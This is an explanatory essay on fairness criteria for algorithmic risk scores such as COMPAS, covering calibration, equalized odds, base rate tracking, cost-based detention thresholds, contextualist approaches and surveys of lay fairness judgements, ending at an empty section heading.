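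Calibration matters to Long because of how people act on scores. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60 percent for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score has a 40 percent chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20 percent for a white defendant. The effect is the same as using a lower threshold for Black defendants. Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly, for instance if each needless detention does more harm in a community that already has many of them. The published abstract therefore goes too far in calling equal false positive rates "morally irrelevant".

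### Eva's base rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion that is not on Hedden's list. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates:

(average score in a) − (average score in b) = p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva defends this criterion because it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The coin example cannot refute the criterion, because the average score is 0.5 and the base rate is 50 percent in both rooms.

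Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is strictly weaker than calibration. Every calibrated score meets it, because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. But a tool that gives average scores of 0.7 and 0.4 to groups with base rates of 50 and 20 percent also meets it, although it overstates the risk in both groups.

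Sufficiency, unlike strict calibration, does not guarantee base rate tracking. The earlier tool gave 800 people in group A and 200 in group B a score of 0.6, and gave everyone else 0.1. If it gave 0.9 instead of 0.6, people with the same score would still have the outcome equally often in both groups. But the groups' average scores would be 0.74 and 0.26, a difference of 48 points, while their base rates differ by only 30. *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports that Eva considers sufficiency, which the paper calls weak calibration, too weak to ensure fairness, and considers base rate tracking at least necessary for it.

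*Reevaluating COMPAS* presents four ways to make the measurement for COMPAS. The method matters because scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities. Counting a medium or high score as 1 and a low score as 0 gives a racial gap of 24 points in ProPublica's data, twice the difference in base rates. Replacing each score with the rearrest rate of everyone who received it should instead give a gap close to the difference in base rates, because COMPAS roughly satisfies sufficiency.

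Base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds. Stewart and colleagues prove that a score can meet both only in trivial cases, and the averages show why. As before, let x and y be the average scores of people with and without the outcome, and suppose both are the same in each group. A group with base rate p then has an average score of y + p(x − y), so the groups' averages differ by

(p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>) × (x − y)

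Replacing calibration with Eva's weaker criterion, base rate tracking, doesn't avoid the choice between fairness criteria. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates, p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>. Suppose people with the predicted outcome average a score of x in both groups, and those without it average y. The groups' average scores then differ by (p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>)(x − y). If the base rates differ, this equals p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub> only when x − y is 1. Because scores run from 0 to 1, x must then be 1 and y must be 0, so prediction must be perfect.

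Airport screening counts against Eva's intuition because it treats passengers alike despite their different risks. Eva could answer that equal screening is a policy about how to treat people, and that accurate estimates of their risks would still differ. Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that base rate tracking is closely related to an account of fairness to individuals that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. If so, it may appeal to people who doubt that fairness is about group averages.

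### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts that the coin-reading algorithm is fair but denies that the result shows much about tools like COMPAS. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, and one could work it out by tossing the coin a thousand times. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of a risk tool have to use records of other people.

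Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally. If an insurer sets a driver's premium using only her own record, it judges her by what she has done. If it uses the accident record of other people her age, it makes her pay for conduct she isn't responsible for. This conflicts with the principle of treating people as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh the principle, as when a doctor uses statistics about a patient's group to save the patient's life. But a practice that overrides the principle needs a justification, which may work only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equalized odds could be the criterion that ensures this.

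They illustrate the logic with two imaginary kinds of whale. A healthy red whale of one kind proves that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, but whales of the other kind might still need to be. In the same way, a criterion that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for predictions that use other people's data.

This reply does not dispute premise 2 of the coin argument but limits the argument's conclusion. Hertweck (2023), summarizing the paper, says that the team contests only the argument's relevance to machine learning, not its correctness. However, Hedden's second version covers algorithms that use other people's data, and random rooms seem just as irrelevant there. Viganò and colleagues also show only that equalized odds might be necessary. The principle of treating people as individuals protects everyone a tool judges by others' conduct, but it does not explain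 why mistakes should be equally common among Black and white people.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe some cases in which violating calibration is discriminatory and others in which it isn't. They conclude that arguments from single examples do not generalize. This is a good objection to inferring from one example that fairness always requires a criterion. But one example is enough to prove that fairness does not always require it, and Hedden uses the coins to prove this.

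### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence about a person whatever group the person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that calibration cannot guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups. She illustrates the problem with people who all score 8. The table shows how many of them have the outcome, and all eight subgroups are the same size.

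| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since people who score 8 have an average risk of 80 percent whether they are Black, white, 35 or 20. It isn't calibrated by sex, because the averages are 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a score of 8. That suggests a risk of 80 percent based on her race alone, 67.5 percent based on her sex alone, and 70 percent based on her race, sex and age together. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem.

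Checking more groups helps but, as with Spanning, only a perfect predictor can pass the test for every possible group. Hu adds that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

A defender of calibration could make the smaller claim that if a score is calibrated by race, learning someone's race gives a judge no further information about that person's risk. That holds only if the judge knows nothing about the person besides the score. If the judge also knows the person's sex, race can become informative again. In Hu's table, 90 percent of the Black men and 95 percent of the white men have the outcome, compared with 70 percent of the Black women and 65 percent of the white women.

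Hu thinks that examples like the coins hide this problem because the people in them have only one characteristic besides their score. In the coin case, nothing except the label affects the outcome, so the score means the same for everyone. Her objection therefore leaves the argument against the other ten criteria intact but weakens the reason for keeping calibration. If both that argument and her objection are right, fairness requires none of the eleven criteria, and the impossibility results still create no dilemma.

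### A hiring committee that is equally accurate for men and women

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen tests the claim that calibration is necessary for fairness against ordinary judgements about hiring. He imagines 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. Among both men and women, the hiring committee correctly judges 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 90 percent of the unqualified ones.

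| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified but judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified and judged unqualified | 288 | 432 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of positive judgements that are correct | 84% | 27% |

To detect sex discrimination, researchers often send employers identical applications under male and female names and compare the responses. Such a test would find no bias here, because the committee would have reached the same verdict on any applicant of the other sex. Yet its verdicts are badly miscalibrated. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that one of these three claims must be false:

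- A lack of calibration does not make hiring unfairly biased.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration makes sentencing unfairly biased.

He tentatively rejects the third, at least where different base rates cause the lack of calibration. Denying the first would mean accepting odd complaints. Suppose the committee gave men a bonus that doubled the number of unqualified men who passed. About 72 percent of the men it judged qualified (162 of 226) would then be qualified, still far more than the 27 percent of women. If miscalibration is unfair, the men could complain of bias against them despite the bonus.

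Applied to this example, Long's reasoning about Filbert also counts against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10 percent chance of passing and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one. If people can complain only about inequalities that give them a reason to prefer being in another group, he cannot complain about the lack of calibration.

Defenders of calibration can reply that the committee, unlike the coin-reading algorithm, ignores relevant evidence, because a man is more likely to be qualified than a woman with an identical application. Hedden's view of the unlabelled coins lends some support to this reply, since he would let an algorithm use group membership to achieve calibration. But the reply would mean that fairness requires the committee to count being a woman against an applicant, which many people would call sex discrimination.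 Those who accept this implication can consistently keep calibration as a requirement. Lippert-Rasmussen is unsure how to resolve the conflict, and *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, another version of the paper, allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

### Does history make a difference?

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone dispute that the conclusion about rooms carries over to races. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve accuracy for that group without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. Where past injustice caused the difference, using such a model reinforces the injustice. The reasons to care about unequal performance come from this history, so they do not apply in every possible world. Lazar and Stone can therefore agree that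 unequal accuracy in rooms A and B is harmless.

Hedden admits that room membership, unlike race, has never been a basis for oppression. He would look for the injustice in society, or in how people use a prediction, and would often try to correct it there. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour and cuts taxes for poorer people, so that the charge doesn't have to reduce both traffic and inequality. But he accepts that such remedies are sometimes politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm. The two sides may then recommend the same change while still disagreeing about whether the algorithm was unfair.

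Lazar and Stone's view is not a defence of equalized odds either. COMPAS was almost as accurate overall for Black defendants as for white defendants, and ProPublica's complaint was that it made different kinds of mistakes for the two groups.

David Gray Grant's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, is closer to that complaint. Poor people who would repay a loan often live in the same neighbourhoods, and have the same thin financial records, as people who would not. This makes it harder for them than for richer applicants to show that they are good risks, which Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. His argument explains why a reliable borrower might object to a calibrated score, but it supports gathering better evidence at least as strongly as adjusting the error rates.

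### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity and error rates are relevant to different questions. Predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat people, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has rabies and still treat her, because the disease is fatal without treatment. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find against him in a civil one.

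On this view, a test can be less accurate for one group without being unfair to it. Hellman imagines an exam that reflects women's knowledge better than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on whether its mistakes raise or lower their grades.

Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which seems to reflect how an institution weighs the two kinds of mistake. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45%/28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23%/48%). It would clearly be unfair for a court to convict white defendants only when their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt but Black defendants when it was merely more likely than not, and different ratios look like the same kind of double standard.

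Hellman acknowledges that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence there is against the people in each group. In the coin example, the algorithm uses a threshold of 0.5 in both rooms, yet the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. They are a reason to check the data for bias and to hesitate before using data that perpetuate an earlier injustice.

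Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King start from the idea that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they too look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Someone who cared less about Black defendants would presumably accept more needless detentions among them to prevent the same amount of crime. This explains why Black defendants might take unequal error rates as a sign of indifference, even if nobody designed the tool with race in mind. But the coin-reading algorithm produces unequal ratios even though nobody cares less about either room, so a difference in the ratio doesn't prove that a decision-maker cares less about one group.

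Neither argument contradicts Hedden's conclusion, since he also allows that violating the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. Hellman does disagree with him about calibration, which she thinks matters mainly for belief. Long's example of the judge is a good reply to her, because the judge's false belief about the score leads to unequal treatment.

### What each side has to accept

The coin argument shows that fair prediction does not always require equal false positive rates between groups. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that reading the labels is unfair to people in room B, and none of the critics discussed here says so. Anyone who wants COMPAS to satisfy equalized odds therefore has to explain how race or detention makes its case different from the coin case. Past injustice and the use of other people's records are plausible answers, but neither yet shows why the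 rates should be equal rather than just lower or closer together.

Supporters of calibration have no equally strong argument for their own criterion. They have to explain why calibration by race matters if the same score can be miscalibrated by sex, and what is unfair about a hiring committee that would treat any man and woman with the same application alike. They can answer both questions, but only by relying on judgements their opponents reject.

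Long's premise that a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer another group is also disputed. Whether it holds depends on which probability counts as a person's risk. Filbert's B had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, but 40 percent of the students in his section who deserved an A got a B. The teacher can use only the first figure, because she doesn't know who deserves an A. Filbert may know that his paper was good and care about the second.

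The premise also depends on what we imagine changing. Moving Filbert to section 1 changes nothing about his paper. If a Black defendant imagines being white with the same criminal record, his COMPAS score doesn't change either, because the tool doesn't use race. But if he imagines the life he would probably have had as a white man, the police might have stopped him less often and his record might be shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which exposure to heavy policing is part of what it is to be Black. People who hold this view will deny that we can change a defendant's race without changing anything else. Their disagreement with others is about the nature of race, so statistics about COMPAS cannot settle it.

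If neither calibration nor equalized odds is strictly necessary for fairness, a court that cannot meet both can still act fairly. It may have good reasons to care about each, but arguments about whether one criterion is correct do not determine how much weight those reasons should have in a particular decision.

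## Does the context decide which criterion to use?

Hedden's coins and Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee count against the idea that fairness always requires the same criterion. But a court could still need one criterion and a hospital another. Contextualism is the view that the setting in which people use a system determines which criterion fairness requires.

### One score with two uses

Suppose a county can use a risk score either to detain everyone with a medium or high score until trial, or to offer them a support service, such as help finding housing and work. The table applies ProPublica's error rates for COMPAS to both policies. It ignores how detention and support would affect who is arrested again.

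| | Black defendants | White defendants | If the county detains | If the county offers support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | Needless detention | Help for people who would have managed without it |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | Release of people who have a new arrest | No help for people who needed it |

If the county detains people, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again can complain that they are about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be jailed needlessly. If it offers support instead, the same false positives benefit them. White defendants who would be arrested again then have the stronger complaint, because the tool misses nearly half of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this comparison between detention and services to the legal scholar Sandra Mayson and the philosopher David Gray Grant.

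This is the best evidence for contextualism. The statistics are identical under both policies, so the difference between the complaints must come from what the county does with the score. But the reversal depends on the details of the service. A programme that defendants must attend or risk arrest is partly a burden, and a needless offer does harm if it takes the last place from someone who needed it. The example also shows only which errors people have reason to mind. The claim that those errors should be equally common in each group needs a further argument.

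### Weighing the two errors

A decision-maker who knows how bad each error is can calculate when to act on a risk score. Let p be the probability that a person has the outcome. Let c<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive and c<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c<sub>FP</sub>, because it is a mistake only if the person does not have the outcome. Not acting has an expected cost of p × c<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is therefore better when

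p × c<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − p) × c<sub>FP</sub>

Adding p × c<sub>FP</sub> to both sides and dividing by c<sub>FP</sub> + c<sub>FN</sub> gives

p > c<sub>FP</sub> / (c<sub>FP</sub> + c<sub>FN</sub>)

If needlessly detaining someone is four times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, a court should detain only people whose risk is above 0.8. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9. For a support service, failing to offer support to someone who needs it might be four times as bad as offering it to someone who doesn't, and the threshold would then be 0.2. With these thresholds, a defendant whose risk is 0.5 should be released and offered support.

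Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a more general formula that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Detention has a cost even when it prevents a crime, so their threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the cost, the threshold is 0.5. The simpler formula gives the same result if one measures each error by how much worse it is than the correct decision. A needless detention adds the cost of one detention, while a mistaken release loses a benefit worth two detentions but avoids the cost of one, so the two errors are equally bad and the threshold is again 0.5.

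Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. The threshold has to apply to the risk rather than the score, because people with the same score can have different risks. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that detained everyone who scored 7 would detain women at a lower risk of reoffending than men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

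On this view, the harms at stake in each setting determine the threshold, but fairness always requires treating equally risky people equally.

### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A single threshold usually violates equalized odds, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the threshold. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk above 0.8, and its risk estimates are accurate for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

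| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained defendants, all with a risk of 0.9 | 200 | 200 |
| Released defendants | 800 with a risk of 0.1 | 800 with a risk of 0.7 |
| Needless detentions | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone who would not reoffend | 740 | 260 |
| False positive rate | 2.7% | 7.7% |

The court detains the same number of people in each group, at the same risk, and detains the same number needlessly. Group B's false positive rate is still nearly three times group A's. The whole difference comes from the people the court releases, because fewer of those in group B would stay out of trouble.

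Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard would show up in how a court treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also includes people far from it. A group may therefore have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, or only because its members' risks are spread differently.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the problem with estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County, where 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. They set the threshold for detention at 25 percent, as if society were willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the group's average risk. This lowered the false positive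 rate for Black defendants, but by the time it matched the white rate, the chance that a reoffender ranked above a non-reoffender had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court could equalize false positive rates by learning less about Black defendants, which would help the riskier ones at the expense of the safer ones.

The least harmful way to equalize the rates is to use two thresholds, 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper reverses these figures in one sentence, but the rest of its argument requires this order.) A white defendant with a 20 percent risk would then go to jail while a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk went home. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups. The standard would be too strict for white defendants, and if most violent crime happens within communities, Black communities would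 suffer much of the extra violence. They assume that 25 percent is the right threshold for everyone.

### When errors cost one group more

That assumption fails if the same mistake does more harm in one group than in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long holds that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error in each group, and that thresholds should differ when the harms differ. Suppose members of a poorer group are more likely to lose a job or a home after a few days in jail. If a needless detention is nine times as bad as a mistaken release in that group and four times as bad in the other, the thresholds for detention are 0.9 and 0.8. A defendant with a risk of 0.85 would be released if he belonged to the poorer group and jailed if he belonged to the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms could justify separate thresholds.

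This argument doesn't support equal error rates, although both can lead to different thresholds for different groups. In the Broward example, it would justify thresholds of 31 and 17 percent only if a needless detention, relative to a missed crime, were about 2.2 times as bad for a Black defendant as for a white one. Someone who believes this could defend the policy that equalizes false positive rates. But the two sets of thresholds would match only by coincidence, because if the distribution of risk changed, the thresholds that equalize the rates would change even though detention would be no more or less harmful to anyone.

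Group membership is also a crude guide to how much a mistake harms someone. A white single parent may lose more from a week in jail than a Black defendant without children. A court could instead ask defendants about their jobs and dependants. This would also avoid setting thresholds by race, which matters because American constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect.

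### What justifies unequal treatment?

Costs help a court to choose a threshold, but they do not show which people in different groups it should compare. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose a principle for making that choice. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to. If U is the benefit or harm at stake and J is the feature that justifies giving some people more of it, then for every value j,

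E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b)

Here E is the expected, or average, value. The principle covers only socially salient groups, meaning groups, such as races, that affect how people interact in many areas of life. The people in room A are not such a group, so the coin example cannot refute the principle.

To apply the principle, one first decides which outcomes would be just, and then works out U and J from that decision. Loi and colleagues give two examples:

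- **Cash to keep children in school.** A city wants to give money to all the children who would otherwise drop out, and to nobody else. The benefit is the decision to pay, and what justifies it is the outcome, dropping out. Children with the same outcome should therefore have the same chance of getting the money. This is separation.
- **Advice on racing a Formula 1 car.** A company lets amateurs drive for ten hours and then recommends that they race or stay away. The benefit is surviving the race. Suppose that people have a full claim to safety only if the company recommended racing. The recommendation then justifies the inequality, and people who received the same recommendation should be equally likely to survive. This is sufficiency.

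Each choice has a drawback. If dropping out is less common in one group, separation means a smaller share of the recipients in that group would need the money, which Loi and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. They also admit they chose an unusual moral theory to make the racing example work. Insurance, which they mention in a note, is a more realistic example, since it seems fair for people who pay the same premium to have the same expected claims.

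The principle explains how two people can both want equal treatment and still choose different criteria. It doesn't tell them what J is. In the case of detention before trial, there are at least three possible answers:

- If what justifies detention is that a defendant really would reoffend, J is the outcome and the principle requires separation.
- If it is the defendant's risk on the evidence available at the hearing, people with the same risk should have the same chance of release. A single threshold achieves this, and it may violate both separation and the version of sufficiency that applies to decisions.
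- If only a proven crime can justify locking someone up, a prediction cannot justify it at all, and equalizing the errors would not make it fair.

Loi and colleagues accept this dependence on a prior theory of justice. They say their principle may support neither criterion in most cases. They offer it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for fairness, since even a lottery that decided who goes to jail would satisfy it.

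In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga bases the choice of fairness criterion on the good that a system distributes. The idea comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each social good has its own standard of just distribution, which depends on what the good means to a community. Healthcare, for example, should go to people who need it, regardless of wealth. Wielinga applies this to an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. Benefits should go to people in need, and wrongly withholding them is a serious harm, so Wielinga recommends equal rates of wrongful flags across groups as an approximation.

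The argument from need supports making wrongful flags rare for everyone more directly than it supports making them equally common in each group. It also relies on a shared understanding of what benefits are for, and Wielinga doubts that large and diverse societies share such an understanding of many goods. The approach also does not deal easily with race or gender, which are not goods that anyone distributes.

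### How the data became distorted

A different kind of contextualism relies on facts about data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. A tool that doesn't use race as an input can violate this, because race may have affected its other inputs. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with a different race, so Anthis and Veitch ask when an ordinary fairness criterion can serve as a test for counterfactual fairness. They prove that this depends on how the data became distorted.

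| Distortion | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police and prosecutors record a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Hospitals are more likely to have test results for people who are ill, and for people of higher social status | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the inputs | A bank has data only on people who chose it, partly because of their finances and their group | Sufficiency |

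A counterfactually fair tool can use only information that group membership does not affect. If race distorts only the records, this information follows the same pattern in both groups, so the tool flags them at the same rate. If a hospital's data include too many ill people from one group, illness rates in the data differ between the groups, but the information follows the same pattern among ill people in both, so the tool detects them equally often. If a bank attracts richer customers from one group, average predictions differ between the groups, but customers with the same finances repay equally often, so a given prediction corresponds to the same repayment rate in both.

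Anthis and Veitch checked the results on census data about income, adding an artificial group and each distortion in turn. The fair tool came within half a percentage point of meeting the matching criterion each time, and missed the other two by 8 to 82 points. With measurement error, the fair tool was less accurate than an ordinary tool on the distorted data (77 against 83 percent) but more accurate on the undistorted data (82 against 80 percent). A fairness criterion can therefore appear to reduce accuracy because the data used to measure accuracy are wrong. The gain in accuracy on undistorted data was smaller with selection on the outcome, and there was none with selection on the inputs.

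For COMPAS, the proof would support demographic parity if the difference in arrest rates came entirely from policing, an assumption that resembles the worldview Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". But the proof requires the link between group and outcome to be "purely spurious", which rules out any effect of race on what people do. If segregation and poverty have also led to more crime in some Black neighbourhoods, this condition fails and the proof does not show which criterion to use. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge this limitation and accept that it is unclear what else would change if a defendant's race did, which is also a problem for Long's premise about wishing to belong to another group.

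Researchers could in principle settle how much policing distorts arrest records, which makes this version of contextualism more useful than one that relies only on moral judgement. But it still starts from a moral premise, because someone who thinks fairness means equal treatment for equal risk has no reason to accept counterfactual fairness as the goal.

### Decision trees

Several organisations have turned contextualism into flowcharts for designers. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), who work for the insurer AXA, present one called the Fairness Compass in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*. They believe that the best criterion depends on context, ethical standards and legal requirements. The user answers a series of questions that lead to a criterion. In one example, the OECD's *Human resource management* (2023) applies the Compass to decisions about promoting men and women, and warns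 that other answers could give a different result. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a similar flowchart, the Fairness Tree. Cheng writes in *What is the Fairness Tree?* that it should help organisations find criteria that match their "equity goals".

Users need more than facts to answer the questions. The AI Verify Foundation, which publishes software for testing AI systems, adapted an earlier decision tree for its users. One of its questions is "What do you consider to be fair in your use case?", and the possible answers are equal representation, wrong predictions and correct predictions. Another is whether the user worries more about, for example, qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who get one.

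ProPublica would presumably have chosen wrong predictions and Northpointe correct ones, so the tree would have given each the kind of criterion it already supported. Such a tree can still help a team that has not thought about the choice, because the members must state what worries them and leave a record that others can challenge. It can also help catch mistakes, such as testing for equal false positive rates when the harm comes from false negatives. But it cannot settle a dispute between people who answer its opening question differently. One way to choose an answer is to ask the people the system affects, though they may disagree too.

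### Agreeing on the facts of a case

Fleisher prefers to treat fairness criteria as evidence and has a separate objection to contextualism. Even people who accept contextualism have to decide which features of the context matter, and they can disagree about that while agreeing on all the facts.

A judge and a public defender could agree on all the empirical facts about their county's risk tool and still disagree about whether detention is fair. They could accept the same error rates, the same estimate of how many arrests reflect uneven policing, and the same account of how a week in jail affects defendants of each race. But the judge might think fairness depends only on a defendant's risk and the harm of each mistake. The defender might think it also matters that the county closed schools and clinics in the neighbourhoods where risk is now highest, and that the county should therefore be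 slower to jail people for a risk it helped create.

The judge and the defender can each make a contextualist argument, the judge for a single threshold and the defender for a more lenient one in those neighbourhoods. Even the four-to-one ratio in the threshold formula is partly a moral judgement, because researchers can measure lost wages and injuries but cannot determine how many needless weeks in jail are as bad as one assault. More information about the county would not resolve the disagreement, since neither of them is wrong about the facts.

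## Whose values should choose the criterion?

The judge and the public defender may never agree, but the county has to decide how to use its risk tool, so someone has to choose a criterion on behalf of people who disagree. One proposal is to ask the public.

### What people prefer when asked

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) argue in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* that the right criterion for a given setting is the one that best matches ordinary people's idea of fairness there. They paid 100 online workers to judge algorithms that predict crime and another 100 to judge algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each worker saw up to 20 pairs of algorithms. For each pair, a chart showed the race, sex and actual outcome of ten imaginary people, along with what each algorithm had predicted for them. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall, and the worker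 had to say which was more discriminatory.

A program then estimated which of four criteria best explained each worker's answers: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or predictive parity. It started with equal probabilities for all four and raised a criterion's probability whenever the worker picked the algorithm that was more unequal by that criterion. Demographic parity was the clear match for 80 percent of the workers in the crime scenario and 73 percent in the cancer scenario. The team had expected equal error rates to be the most common match in the crime scenario, but equal false negative rates matched only 4 percent of workers.

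Demographic parity may have done well because it is the easiest criterion to see in a chart. A worker can check it by counting predictions and ignoring outcomes. A typical explanation from a worker was that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". In a smaller test, the team showed workers the calculated disparities under all four criteria. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 workers for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer, short of the majority that Srivastava and colleagues report. The main experiment also left out equal false positive rates, the criterion at the centre of ProPublica's complaint. When the team added it and removed demographic parity, most workers did not clearly match any criterion.

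Participants preferred a different rule in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a study of loan decisions. The 200 participants read about two people who had each applied for $50,000 from a loan officer who had only $50,000 to lend. Participants knew each applicant's repayment rate, such as 70 and 40 percent, and rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the rates (here about $31,800 and $18,200). They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one at all four pairs of rates tested, and as fairer than giving everything to one applicant except when the rates were very far apart.

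Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it has little to do with calibration within groups. Their participants divided money between two individuals and never compared groups or saw a prediction turn out wrong. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, because one person could both dislike an algorithm that flags only Black women and want loan money divided in proportion to repayment rates.

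In a second experiment, 1,800 people also learned the applicants' races. The proportional split remained the most popular overall. But when one applicant was much more likely to repay, participants rated giving him all the money as fairer than an equal split only if he was Black. None of the three rules takes race into account, so none fully describes these participants' judgments.

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, looked for groups of people with similar preferences. They showed 837 Americans the predictions of two imaginary hiring models for ten applicants, asked which model was better, and repeated this twenty times. From the answers they estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, four of performance and three of fairness, and sorted the participants into five clusters:

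| Participants | Main preference |
|---|---|
| 377 | Correctly rejecting people who were not hired; no leaning on fairness |
| 368 | Being right about the people the model recommends; no leaning on fairness |
| 41 | Equal true positive rates, and recommending highly qualified people |
| 29 | Little weight on either of those, and no clear view on demographic parity |
| 22 | Demographic parity |

Under 3 percent of participants were in the cluster that favoured demographic parity, which had been by far the most popular measure six years earlier, and 89 percent showed no leaning for or against the fairness measures. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory and kept accuracy equal, whereas Yokota and Nakao asked which model was better. Yokota and Nakao's sample was also unusual, since 95 percent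 had built a machine learning model and 89 percent were white. In addition, each person made only twenty choices, which is few for estimating seven weights, particularly when some of the measures overlap.

People who have longer to think give more complicated answers. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people who had no expertise in AI, and analysed the answers of the 26 who were willing to judge a credit model by its outcomes. Participants chose which characteristics to protect, a fairness measure for each, and how much unfairness to tolerate. Many wanted to protect more than sex and age, and 15 included whether an applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty used different measures for different characteristics, and nobody chose demographic parity. They often tolerated gaps of less than 6 percent, whereas developers commonly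 accept 10 or 20 percent.

The most popular measure, which participants chose for 31 of 128 pairings, requires that a prediction stay the same if one characteristic of a person changes and nothing else does. Any model that doesn't use the characteristic passes, so this measure is easier to satisfy than the counterfactual fairness that Anthis and Veitch study. COMPAS would pass it for race, so people who want this measure might find nothing wrong with the tool that started the controversy.

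### What a preference survey can justify

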